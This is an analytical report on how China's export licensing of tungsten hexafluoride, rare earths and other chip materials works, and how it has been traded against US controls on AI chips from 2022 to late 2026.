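China's tungsten exports to Japan fell to almost nothing from January 2026, according to Sinolytics' *Targeted cut*. The South China Morning Post, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were only 50% below their 2025 monthly average. The two figures may cover different products. Either way, Japan's gas makers had trouble replacing Chinese tungsten powder.

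In April the Korean trade publication The Elec reported that Kanto Denka and another Japanese producer, Central Glass, had warned Samsung and other customers of possible disruptions. Their stocks would last only until May or June. Later reports said both would stop production in July but differed on whether the halt would be permanent. TrendForce called their exit "rumored". According to figures it relayed, the two companies make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes a year out of a world total of 8,000 to 9,000.

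Reports of soaring tungsten hexafluoride prices should be read with care. The average price in Chinese customs data tripled in April to $149.79 a kilogram, according to 赵, in *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%*. But that was only 28% more than a year earlier, so the March figure was unusually low. China exported just 64 tonnes in January and February combined, according to SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026), so a few shipments can change the average. Other evidence still points to a large increase. Quoted prices in China for 99.999% pure gas more than tripled in a year, and Korean suppliers raised theirs by 70% to 90%.

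Fabs can afford the April price. World output of about 8,500 tonnes, divided among the roughly 108 million large wafers made each year, is less than 80 grams per wafer. That amount costs about $12, a tiny fraction of what a leading-edge wafer sells for.

Finding enough gas of the right purity is harder because new capacity takes 18 to 24 months to build and qualify. Supply was still tightening in late July, when Peric switched to market-based pricing, according to DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026). In September, Liu (2026) reported in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* that new memory plants in South Korea, the United States and China were pushing up demand.

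The industry's wafer use still kept growing in the third quarter, after the reported halt in Japan. Stockpiles may have covered part of the shortfall, so this growth doesn't prove that fabs can do without the Japanese plants. Some flash memory makers have also begun to replace tungsten with molybdenum, but a fab can't make that change quickly in an existing product.

### Hydrogen bromide

Hydrogen bromide etches straight-sided features into silicon and removes very little of the thin oxide underneath, which makes it useful for shaping transistors. Producers make it from hydrogen and bromine, and extract the bromine from brines such as the Dead Sea.

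The Israeli company ICL controls about 40% of the world's bromine supply, according to The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*. Tom's Hardware reported that South Korea gets 90% of its bromine imports from Israel. The 90% figure covers all bromine, including bromine used in flame retardants, so fabs' dependence on Israel may differ.

After the war began in February 2026, bromine rose to more than $12,000 a tonne, about twice its usual price. At $12 a kilogram it is still cheap for a chipmaker, but it is too toxic to store in very large amounts. Korean stocks typically cover up to six months. The United States and Jordan also produce bromine, so Korean buyers would have other possible suppliers in a long cutoff. A purifier would still have to show that gas made from the new bromine met each fab's requirements.

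### Which gases a fab can replace quickly

| Gas | Can the fab reuse it? | Main raw materials | Best short-term response to a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Yes | Air | Recycle, replace laser gas less often, buy from another refinery |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Rarely at chip grade | Fluorspar, sulphuric acid | Use another purifier |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | No | Ammonia, fluorine | Buy from another producer; use fluorine on some machines |
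| Tungsten hexafluoride | No | Tungsten, fluorine | Draw on stocks and the remaining qualified plants |
| Hydrogen bromide | No | Bromine, hydrogen | Find other bromine; use another etching gas after testing |

A fab can reduce its neon purchases within months without changing the chip. Hydrogen fluoride gets used up, but South Korea could replace Japan's supply quickly because Korean companies already knew how to purify it and could still buy the crude material. Japan's tungsten hexafluoride makers, by contrast, had working plants and qualified products in 2026 but could not get enough tungsten powder.

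Chipmakers also have fewer other users to take these gases from than they did with helium. They use about three-quarters of the world's neon for lithography and nearly all of its tungsten hexafluoride, whereas other industries normally use four-fifths of its helium. If a quarter of the tungsten hexafluoride supply disappears, chipmakers have to absorb almost all of the loss.

They could, however, compete for the tungsten used to make the gas. Tungsten hexafluoride is about 62% tungsten by weight, so the two Japanese companies need roughly 1,300 tonnes of the metal a year. The world mines around 80,000 tonnes, perhaps 16,000 of it outside China, and most goes into cutting tools and other heavy industrial products. Enough tungsten is therefore mined outside China to keep both plants running, if refiners there can make pure enough powder and chipmakers are willing to outbid toolmakers.

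## How China's export licensing works and how far it reaches

Chinese companies need a government licence to export gallium, germanium, many tungsten products and seven of the rare earths. The Ministry of Commerce can approve, delay or refuse each application, so it can restrict exports to one country while supplying another without changing any published rule. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission for some trade outside China, including trade in parts for chipmaking machines. It has suspended those rules until 10 January 2027.

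### How an exporter gets a licence

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. It covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. Anything that helps increase "military potential" also counts as dual-use, so the government can control almost any advanced material. Under the law, as translated in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)*, the government can ban exports to a chosen country or company and retaliate against a country that abuses export controls to harm China.

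A regulation from December 2024 adds the procedure. The steps below come from CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University:

1. The exporter checks whether its product is on the control list, the ministry's list of dual-use items.
2. It applies with the contract, a technical description of the product, and documents certifying who will use it and for what. The end user promises not to change the use or pass the product on without the ministry's permission.
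3. The ministry decides within 45 working days, or about nine weeks.
4. Customs releases the goods once the exporter presents the licence.
5. The exporter reports when the goods arrive and how the buyer installs and uses them.

The 45-day limit excludes time spent on expert opinions and site visits, and it doesn't apply to cases that need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. An exporter can ask for a review of a refusal, but the result is final.

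An ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts up to a year, so a magnet maker that supplies the same customer every month would need twelve a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but the exporter must have its own compliance system, a record of past exports and fairly stable customers.

The ministry also keeps two lists of foreign companies, a watchlist and an entity list. It can put a company on the watchlist for failing to cooperate with checks on how it uses Chinese goods. Exporters can't use a general licence to supply a company on the watchlist, and the 45-day limit no longer applies. In more serious cases, the ministry can put a company on the entity list and ban all sales of dual-use items to it.

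### From gallium to heavy rare earths

China introduced export licensing for gallium and germanium in August 2023. That December it banned exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths and for making rare-earth metals and some magnets. The ban was partly a tightening of older rules, since Sanderson traces restrictions on rare-earth processing technology to at least 2002.

The first ban aimed at one country, Notice 46, came on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. It bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the notice, the ministry will also in principle refuse licences to send gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will examine graphite exports more strictly. The ministry warned that it would hold people in any country legally responsible for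 passing such goods on to American buyers.

In February 2025 China added products containing tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium to the licensing system. The indium products include indium phosphide for lasers.

China extended export licensing to the seven rare earths in April 2025. *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (Huld, 2025) lists the controlled items, which include metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, and sputtering targets for depositing thin films. Samarium-cobalt magnets are also on the list, as are neodymium magnets that contain the heavy rare earths dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium itself and neodymium magnets that contain neither of those two elements need no licence.

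A buyer whose motor runs cool enough can therefore avoid the licence by using a magnet without heavy rare earths. The buyer may still face a delay, because customs can hold a shipment it suspects of containing controlled goods while the exporter shows that it contains none.

### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 the ministry issued six notices. Two of them, on synthetic diamond and on lithium batteries and graphite, have little to do with the materials for AI chips. The other four concern rare earths:

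- **Notice 57** added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, bringing the number of controlled rare earths to 12 out of 17. It includes erbium for optical fibre.
- **Notice 56** added refining equipment. The list in China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025) includes extraction tanks with mixing chambers of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres, the mixer-settlers that a refinery needs by the hundred. It even includes motors for stirring the precipitation tanks.
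- **Notice 62** tightened the controls on technology. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to rare-earth mining, separation or magnet making abroad without permission, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026).
- **Notice 61** applied to companies outside China.

The equipment and technology rules would have done most to slow new refineries abroad. A company that had already bought its tanks from China might still have needed a licence for a spare stirrer motor or a Chinese engineer's advice.

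Under Notice 61, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), another translation, gives two lists. One has thirteen raw materials, such as dysprosium oxide and yttrium metal. The other has magnets, sputtering targets, and parts that contain the listed magnets. A licence would be necessary in any of these cases:

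- A company makes a magnet, target or part abroad, and the listed Chinese raw materials in it account for at least 0.1% of its value.
- A company makes any of the listed goods abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.
- A company re-exports any of the listed goods that originally came from China.

The re-export rule took effect immediately and lasted about a month, until the ministry suspended the package on 7 November. The rules for foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December 2025, never took effect.

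### The clause on chips and AI

Under Notice 61, the ministry would in principle refuse to license sales to foreign militaries, to companies on its watchlist or entity list, and to subsidiaries in which those companies hold at least 50%. It would also refuse to license sales for military use.

The ministry would decide licence applications case by case when the goods were for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. It would do the same for goods used to make the equipment and materials for such chips, and for goods used in research on AI with potential military uses.

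This clause covers the listed magnets, targets and parts when someone wants them for making advanced chips. The chips themselves are not on either list in the notice. Lawyers at Jones Day read the clause the same way in Mondaq's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items*. Some accounts make it sound broader, such as Huld's, which says the controls apply to chips of these types.

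The memory threshold fits flash memory, which has hundreds of layers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM, made by stacking a dozen or so chips, so the clause does not clearly cover it. China Policy's *Beijing tightens rare earth exports tied to semiconductors* (2025) cites a Caixin report of a further 18-nanometre threshold for DRAM. The notice contains no such threshold, although American controls on chipmaking equipment do. AI processors are well below 14 nanometres, so the clause would cover parts for the fabs that make them.

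It isn't clear how much "case by case" review would change, because the ministry already considers the end user and end use of every application. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, also asks how it would differ from the ordinary review. The AI category is just as vague. The ministry would in principle refuse goods that could improve military capabilities, but would consider goods for AI research with "potential" military uses. Most general-purpose AI could fit both descriptions, so the ministry could justify either refusing an application or considering it.

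### Would a lithography machine or a chip need a licence?

If the October rules were in force, they might not cover an EUV machine that ASML shipped from the Netherlands to a fab in the United States. The machine contains magnets, and some of their dysprosium probably comes from China. But the notice lists "parts, components, and modules" containing such magnets, and a complete lithography machine is not clearly any of these.

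However, exporters must give their customers a declaration form attached to the notice, and the form's wording extends the rule to any product that "can be used independently" if controlled Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1% of its value. On this reading, a complete machine could need a licence.

It would probably still fall below the threshold. An EUV machine costs roughly $200 million, and 0.1% of that is $200,000. Neodymium doesn't count towards this amount because it isn't one of the thirteen raw materials. The highest price that Sanderson gives for dysprosium oxide is $2,377 a kilogram, from August 2011. Even at that price the machine would have to contain:

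$200,000 / $2,377 per kg ≈ 84 kg of dysprosium oxide

That is about 73 kilograms of dysprosium metal, enough for nearly 1.5 tonnes of magnets with 5% dysprosium. At lower prices, the machine would need more to reach the threshold. Terbium costs more, so a machine that used a lot of it would reach the threshold with less metal.

A part reaches the threshold much more easily, and the smaller the part around the magnet, the more likely it is to need a licence. A motor worth $10,000 reaches the threshold with only $10 of dysprosium oxide, which is about 4 grams at the 2011 price or 42 grams at a tenth of that price. A motor with a kilogram of magnets containing 5% dysprosium would exceed both amounts.

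| Shipment between two foreign countries | Licence under Notice 61? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made dysprosium magnet | Yes | No minimum value for goods from China |
| Foreign-made motor with Chinese dysprosium | Usually | Part containing a listed magnet; low threshold |
| Complete EUV machine | Probably not | Not clearly listed; content probably under 0.1% |
| Etching-chamber part coated with Chinese yttrium oxide | No | Neither the oxide nor the coated part is listed |
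| AI accelerator | No | Not listed; only traces of rare earths, if any |

The rules would therefore have affected ASML mostly through its suppliers and its spare parts. A German company would have needed a Chinese licence to send motors to the Netherlands, and so would ASML to send a replacement motor to a fab in South Korea. This fits the warning in October 2025 that the rules could delay ASML's shipments by weeks. Sending the same motor to a fab in mainland China would have needed no licence, because the notice covers only exports to other places.

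Notice 61 omits yttrium oxide, which is surprising given how much etching machines depend on it. China can already restrict the oxide at its own border under the April rules, but Notice 61 would not stop a Japanese company from selling TSMC a part it has coated with the oxide.

### How it compares with the American rules

Crowell & Moring (2025), an American law firm, described Notice 61 as China's version of two US rules, the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule. The 2024 regulation had already given the ministry power over such foreign-made goods, but Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) calls the notice the ministry's first detailed interpretation of how to use that power.

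Under the US de minimis rule, a foreign-made product usually comes under US export controls if controlled American parts or materials make up more than 25% of its value, though the limit is lower for some products and destinations. China's 0.1% threshold is 250 times lower, and it is even easier to exceed because the ministry would also apply it to parts as small as a single magnet.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology and sets no minimum value for their American content. A processor from a Taiwanese fab can need an American licence because the fab used American software or equipment, even if the chip has no American parts. The US government uses this rule to stop TSMC and others from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

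China's equivalent covers rare-earth goods that a foreign plant makes with Chinese mining, refining, magnet or recycling technology. CSET's English version suggests that the goods must also contain Chinese rare earths. The Chinese text, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), has no such condition, and White & Case also says in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* that the origin of the rare earths doesn't matter. A foreign refinery that used Chinese technology to separate Australian ore would therefore need China's permission to export the dysprosium oxide it produced.

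The American rule reaches much further into AI. Nearly every advanced fab uses American tools and software, so the United States can decide who may buy the finished processors. Notice 61 would have let China restrict only some of the parts and materials used to make them. Once a fab had its machines and spare parts, China could not have controlled where the chips went.

### Bans on Japan and on named companies

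In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to Japan for military users, military purposes and any other use that could enhance Japan's military capabilities. It was responding to remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about defending Taiwan. In February China put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on its entity list, including Japan's space agency and units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It put another 20 on its watchlist, including TDK, a major magnet maker.

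The ban's wording does not target civilian buyers, but China's shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan almost stopped, and companies that make coatings for chip equipment ran short. The ministry could refuse many of these buyers under the last part of the ban, because almost any advanced industry might enhance a country's military capabilities. It could also leave their applications unanswered. How officials handle applications matters more to a chipmaker than whether the published ban mentions chips.

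On 22 June 2026 the ministry banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, including MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also forbids people in any other country to supply these companies with Chinese dual-use items. The ban was a response to the Pentagon adding Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of companies it believes help the Chinese military.

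Analysts called the June ban largely symbolic, according to The Standard's *China targets US rare earth and other firms with export controls* (2026). George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said most of the companies would not do business in China anyway. That is probably true of the defence contractors, but less clearly so of the two rare-earth companies, which are building up American magnet production. If they run short of dysprosium or terbium, Beijing's rules forbid even a trader in South Korea to sell them Chinese material.

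China has also used the list to make concessions. In November 2025 it lifted restrictions on 15 American companies and organisations and suspended those on another 16 for a year, according to *中方暫停兩用物項對美出口管制措施1年 涉鎵鍺銻等關鍵材料* (莊, 2025). China has since extended the suspensions by two months.

In August 2026, China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States after new American restrictions on Chinese technology, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). The truce therefore did not stop new controls, although these do not directly affect chip materials.

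### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences (2023) | All countries | In force |
| Rare-earth technology ban (2023) | All countries | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (2024) | United States | In force |
| Refusal of gallium, germanium and antimony licences (2024) | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
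| Tungsten, indium and related licences (2025) | All countries | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | All countries | In force |
| Five more rare earths, equipment, technology and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | All countries | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Military-use ban and company lists (2026) | Japan | In force |
| Ban on ten companies (June 2026) | United States | In force |

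China has suspended only the October 2025 package of its rare-earth controls, although news reports often say it has suspended them all. Chinese suppliers still need a licence to export dysprosium or gallium to American companies, though the ministry no longer refuses American buyers of gallium by default. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that the latest extension suspends the restrictions specific to the United States but does not eliminate China's export-control system.

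Suspension is also much weaker than repeal, because the rules return if Beijing does nothing. The original notice suspending the October package, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) from China's Ministry of Commerce, is a single sentence with an end date. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, accordingly gives 11 January 2027 as the starting date for Notice 61.

Beijing linked the suspension to its truce with Washington, which also suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But the October package applies to every country, so the Dutch company ASML and its suppliers could face the rules again if talks between China and the US fail.

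### Delays and approvals

The ministry doesn't publish its approval rate. The best early figure comes from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, which said in June 2025 that China had granted about a quarter of the hundreds of applications its industry had submitted since April. Many of the rest were still waiting, so the refusal rate was below 75%. But some carmakers had already stopped production lines, and the delay harmed them as much as a refusal would have.

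Magnet exports then began to recover. Sanderson reports that magnet exports to the United States were back at their 2024 average by July, and that China's total magnet exports were higher in 2025 than in 2024. Exports of dysprosium and terbium oxide recovered much less. Keen and Georges (2026) report in *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* that by December, magnet exports had risen to nearly five times their May level, while exports of less processed rare earths were 15.8% below their average for the year.

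Huld attributes the spring drop to a backlog of paperwork rather than a deliberate cut, noting that total rare-earth exports in June were 60.3% higher than a year earlier. A backlog surely played a part, because the ministry had to process a flood of applications under new rules. But the total includes lanthanum and cerium, which need no licence, so its recovery is weak evidence of how the ministry treated heavy rare earths. The difference between magnets and oxides suggests a policy as well, since China earns more by selling finished magnets and foreign magnet makers need the oxides to compete.

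General licences have made the system faster for some buyers. The ministry confirmed in December 2025 that it had approved some for rare earths, according to People's Daily Online's *China approves general export licenses for rare earth-related items* (2025). But they are narrower than the regulation permits. Asia Financial's *China Says It'll Approve Rare Earth Licences For ‘Civilian Use’* reports that only large Chinese companies can get them, and that each licence lasts a year and covers one customer. A small supplier of coating materials would still have to apply for every shipment.

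Officially, the ministry approves applications for genuine civilian use, but it also bargains over how easily it grants licences. In late 2026 it offered the European Union a special channel for rare-earth licences and said that approvals for Europe would continue even if the truce with the United States ended. In return it wanted European help with China's purchases of dual-use goods, according to Realtid's *Glädjebesked för EU* (2026).

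### What Beijing learns from applications

Chinese officials learn from every application who needs a material and why. Sanderson reports that German carmakers had to promise in a letter, for each batch of magnets, that nobody would use them for military purposes. He argues that Beijing now has unprecedented insight into Western dependence, while Western companies often can't see all of their own supply chains.

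That is plausible, because a company usually knows its direct suppliers but not their suppliers. An application to export yttrium oxide might name the coating company, the toolmaker and the type of machine. With enough applications, officials could work out which coating company would be hardest to replace. Notice 61 would give them more information, since each foreign exporter would have to apply to the ministry and tell the next buyer how much Chinese rare earth the product contained.

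The ministry can inspect foreign end users and may put those that don't cooperate on the watchlist. But people and companies in China need the ministry's consent before they accept a foreign government's inspection on export-control matters. The regulation sets fines of up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) for breaking this rule. The rule would apply if American officials wanted to check how a Chinese data centre was using imported AI chips.

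### Smuggling and rerouting

Chinese metals still reached the United States after the December 2024 ban. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped to more than 3,800 tonnes between December 2024 and April 2025, although neither country mines much antimony. Gallium also seems to have arrived through other countries. These metals are easy to reroute because a refiner can melt them together with metal from elsewhere, which makes their origin harder to trace than that of a finished magnet or a coated part.

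The price gap gives smugglers a strong incentive. In November 2026 a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $9,000 in China and $1.15 million in Europe, a potential profit of about $1.14 million before transport and bribes. Under the Export Control Law, an unlicensed exporter with sales of this size loses the proceeds and pays a fine of five to ten times their value. For a fine of F and a profit of G, smuggling pays on average if the chance of getting caught, p, is below:

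p = G / (F + G)

A fine of ten times the sale, or $11.5 million, would alone deter smugglers only if the authorities caught at least 9% of shipments, or one in eleven. With a fine of five times the sale, they would have to catch 17%. The actual deterrent in China is stronger, because courts can also imprison smugglers and the ministry can refuse a company's licence applications for five years.

Those penalties mean less to a trader in Thailand or South Korea. The law allows China to punish foreigners who break its export rules abroad, but China would need some way to collect a fine. A ban on buying from China would be a more credible threat. A trader that also sells Chinese magnets could lose that business by diverting a few tonnes of yttrium. A company set up for a single shipment would have little to lose.

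## How mineral leverage and US controls on AI chips are traded against each other

Under the truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, China suspended its October rare-earth rules in exchange for the United States suspending a new rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American officials have also linked some decisions on AI chips to the supply of rare earths. Other chip decisions came soon before or after a Chinese move on minerals, but there is no public evidence that either side traded one for the other.

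### How a country gains power over a network

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use economic networks to coerce others. Business tends to concentrate in a few hubs because large suppliers have lower costs and learn more from practice, and because in some networks each new user makes the service more useful to the others. A government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

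To use a hub in these ways, a government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies there. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with the internet and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and cut countries off from it. The United States could also collect a great deal of information from the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for shutting another country out.

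This account fits American power over chips well, because advanced fabs depend on American tools and software and the Commerce Department has rules to exploit that dependence. It fits rare earths less neatly, because Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. That exclusion might apply to copper, but it hardly applies to heavy rare earths, which almost nobody outside China could refine until 2025.

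China had dominated refining for years, but its leverage grew after 2020 partly because it built the institutions needed to use that dominance. Farrell wrote on his blog in October 2025 that Beijing had earlier relied on informal obstacles, such as the unexplained blockages of rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010. It now has a law, a licensing system and officials to run them. Farrell and Newman had warned in 2019 that targeted countries might copy American methods, and Farrell argues that China deliberately did so.

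Edward Fishman writes in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85% and China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90%, so both the United States and China meet this test.

### American controls since October 2022

The Commerce Department has built up its controls in stages:

- In October 2022 it began to require licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips.
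- In October 2023 it closed a gap in those rules. Nvidia had been selling China chips that exchanged data more slowly but had nearly the same computing power. The department stopped using data-exchange speed as a test and looked at performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.
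- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools, and blacklisted about 140 companies.
- In January 2025 it issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

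Most of these rules came before China's controls on rare earths. Later decisions on chips became entangled with minerals to very different degrees.

### December 2024: retaliation without a bargain

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the December 2024 chip rule. VOA reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation. The timing and choice of materials support that view.

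However, neither government publicly offered to withdraw its measure if the other did, so it was not an exchange. China suspended the ban in November 2025 under the wider truce, while the United States kept its controls on HBM.

### The H20 and the magnets

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Later that month the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped its sale there. The tariffs explain China's licences better than the H20 restriction does, since the restriction came later, and no public evidence ties the restriction to the rare earths.

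The return of H20 sales to China did involve minerals. In late May, with car factories short of magnets, Washington also restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, which let Synopsys and Cadence sell there again. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) reports that American officials acknowledged making concessions on chip controls in return for easier access to rare earths.

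When Nvidia announced in mid-July that it would resume H20 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." His statement is clear evidence that the administration treated the chip as part of the exchange, but weaker evidence that China would have withheld magnets without the H20 sales, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person.

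In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US industry depended on potential adversaries, including China, "who can hold it over our head", according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on Farrell's blog Programmable Mutter.

### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule. The department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled American goods, but until then a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, a subsidiary faces the same restrictions as its listed parents if together they own at least 50% of it, for example if two own 25% each.

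China announced its October package ten days later. At Busan, the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The two governments also extended their suspensions to the same date. The Busan agreement is the best documented case of American technology controls being traded against minerals.

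Each side mostly gave up new measures. The US affiliates rule had applied for six weeks, and the main parts of China's October package had not yet taken effect. The older US controls on chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force, as did China's licensing requirements for the seven rare earths.

The two governments also disagree about whether China has kept its side of the deal. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Beijing to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", according to The National. A former senior official told the newspaper that some in the government think China has "overpromised and underdelivered".

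Trade figures give that complaint some support. China's magnet exports to Europe rose 60% in November 2025 from a year earlier, but US imports fell 11%, according to CSIS. One month's figures can't show that Beijing was holding shipments back, since American buyers may have ordered less. This ambiguity is a weakness in the bargain, because China can keep its promise on paper and still approve licences slowly, while anyone can check whether Washington has suspended a published rule.

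### H200 sales

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The decision came about five weeks after the Busan truce, but no official seems to have said it was made in exchange for minerals. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute it to months of lobbying by Huang. The truce may have made the decision easier, but that is a guess.

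By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. If the approved chips were about as powerful as those smuggled into China in 2024, they would have added roughly 40% to 60% to the country's AI computing capacity. That range is based on a Center for a New American Security paper, which gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled that year, or 6% to 10% of China's capacity. The total was therefore equal to about 1.4 to 2.3 million such chips.

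Beijing also signalled that it would limit purchases of the chips because it did not want Chinese companies to rely on American processors. Permission to sell AI chips is therefore a weaker bargaining tool than it looks.

### The overseas data-centre rule

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

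The Commerce Department released a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings.

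A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That cluster is small for companies that train leading models, so the rule allows modest rentals but not frontier training. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops.

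The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Operators have to check who owns their customers, so the rule also gives the US government information about those customers.

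The US restriction on renting out remote access to advanced AI chips may face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

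China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. It said American practices "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, though letting the suspension expire would have been an easy way to retaliate against the rule.

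The table sums up the evidence for each episode.

| Date | American decision | Chinese decision | Evidence of a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and tools | Ban on gallium and germanium to the US | Retaliation, but no bargain |
| April 2025 | H20 ban | Licences for seven rare earths | None; tariffs explain the Chinese move better |
| Summer 2025 | Design software and H20 allowed again | Easier access to rare earths | Strong; officials linked them |
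| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended | October package suspended | Very strong; matching suspensions |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | None identified | None public |
| November 2026 | Overseas data-centre rule | Threat of countermeasures; gallium ban still suspended | None |

### Does mineral leverage limit what Washington can do?

CSIS argues that rare-earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. The software, H20 and affiliates-rule episodes support this, because in each case Washington withdrew or suspended a restriction while trying to secure rare earths.

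But Washington kept tightening its restrictions after Busan. In June 2026 it moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip controls, and China's commerce ministry urged it to reverse course, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The same month, the Pentagon added Alibaba and others to its list of Chinese military companies. In November, Washington restricted overseas data centres and then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that US officials suspected of helping supply China with restricted chips.

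The data-centre rule is the strongest evidence against a firm limit. The Commerce Department issued it, but credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the trade talks with China, so he would have had to deal with any new rare-earth cutoff. According to Politico, cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, he pushed the rule through anyway.

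Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Huang had resigned four days earlier over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues describe bipartisan pressure for tighter controls after the scandal. Trump later helped get Huang reinstated.

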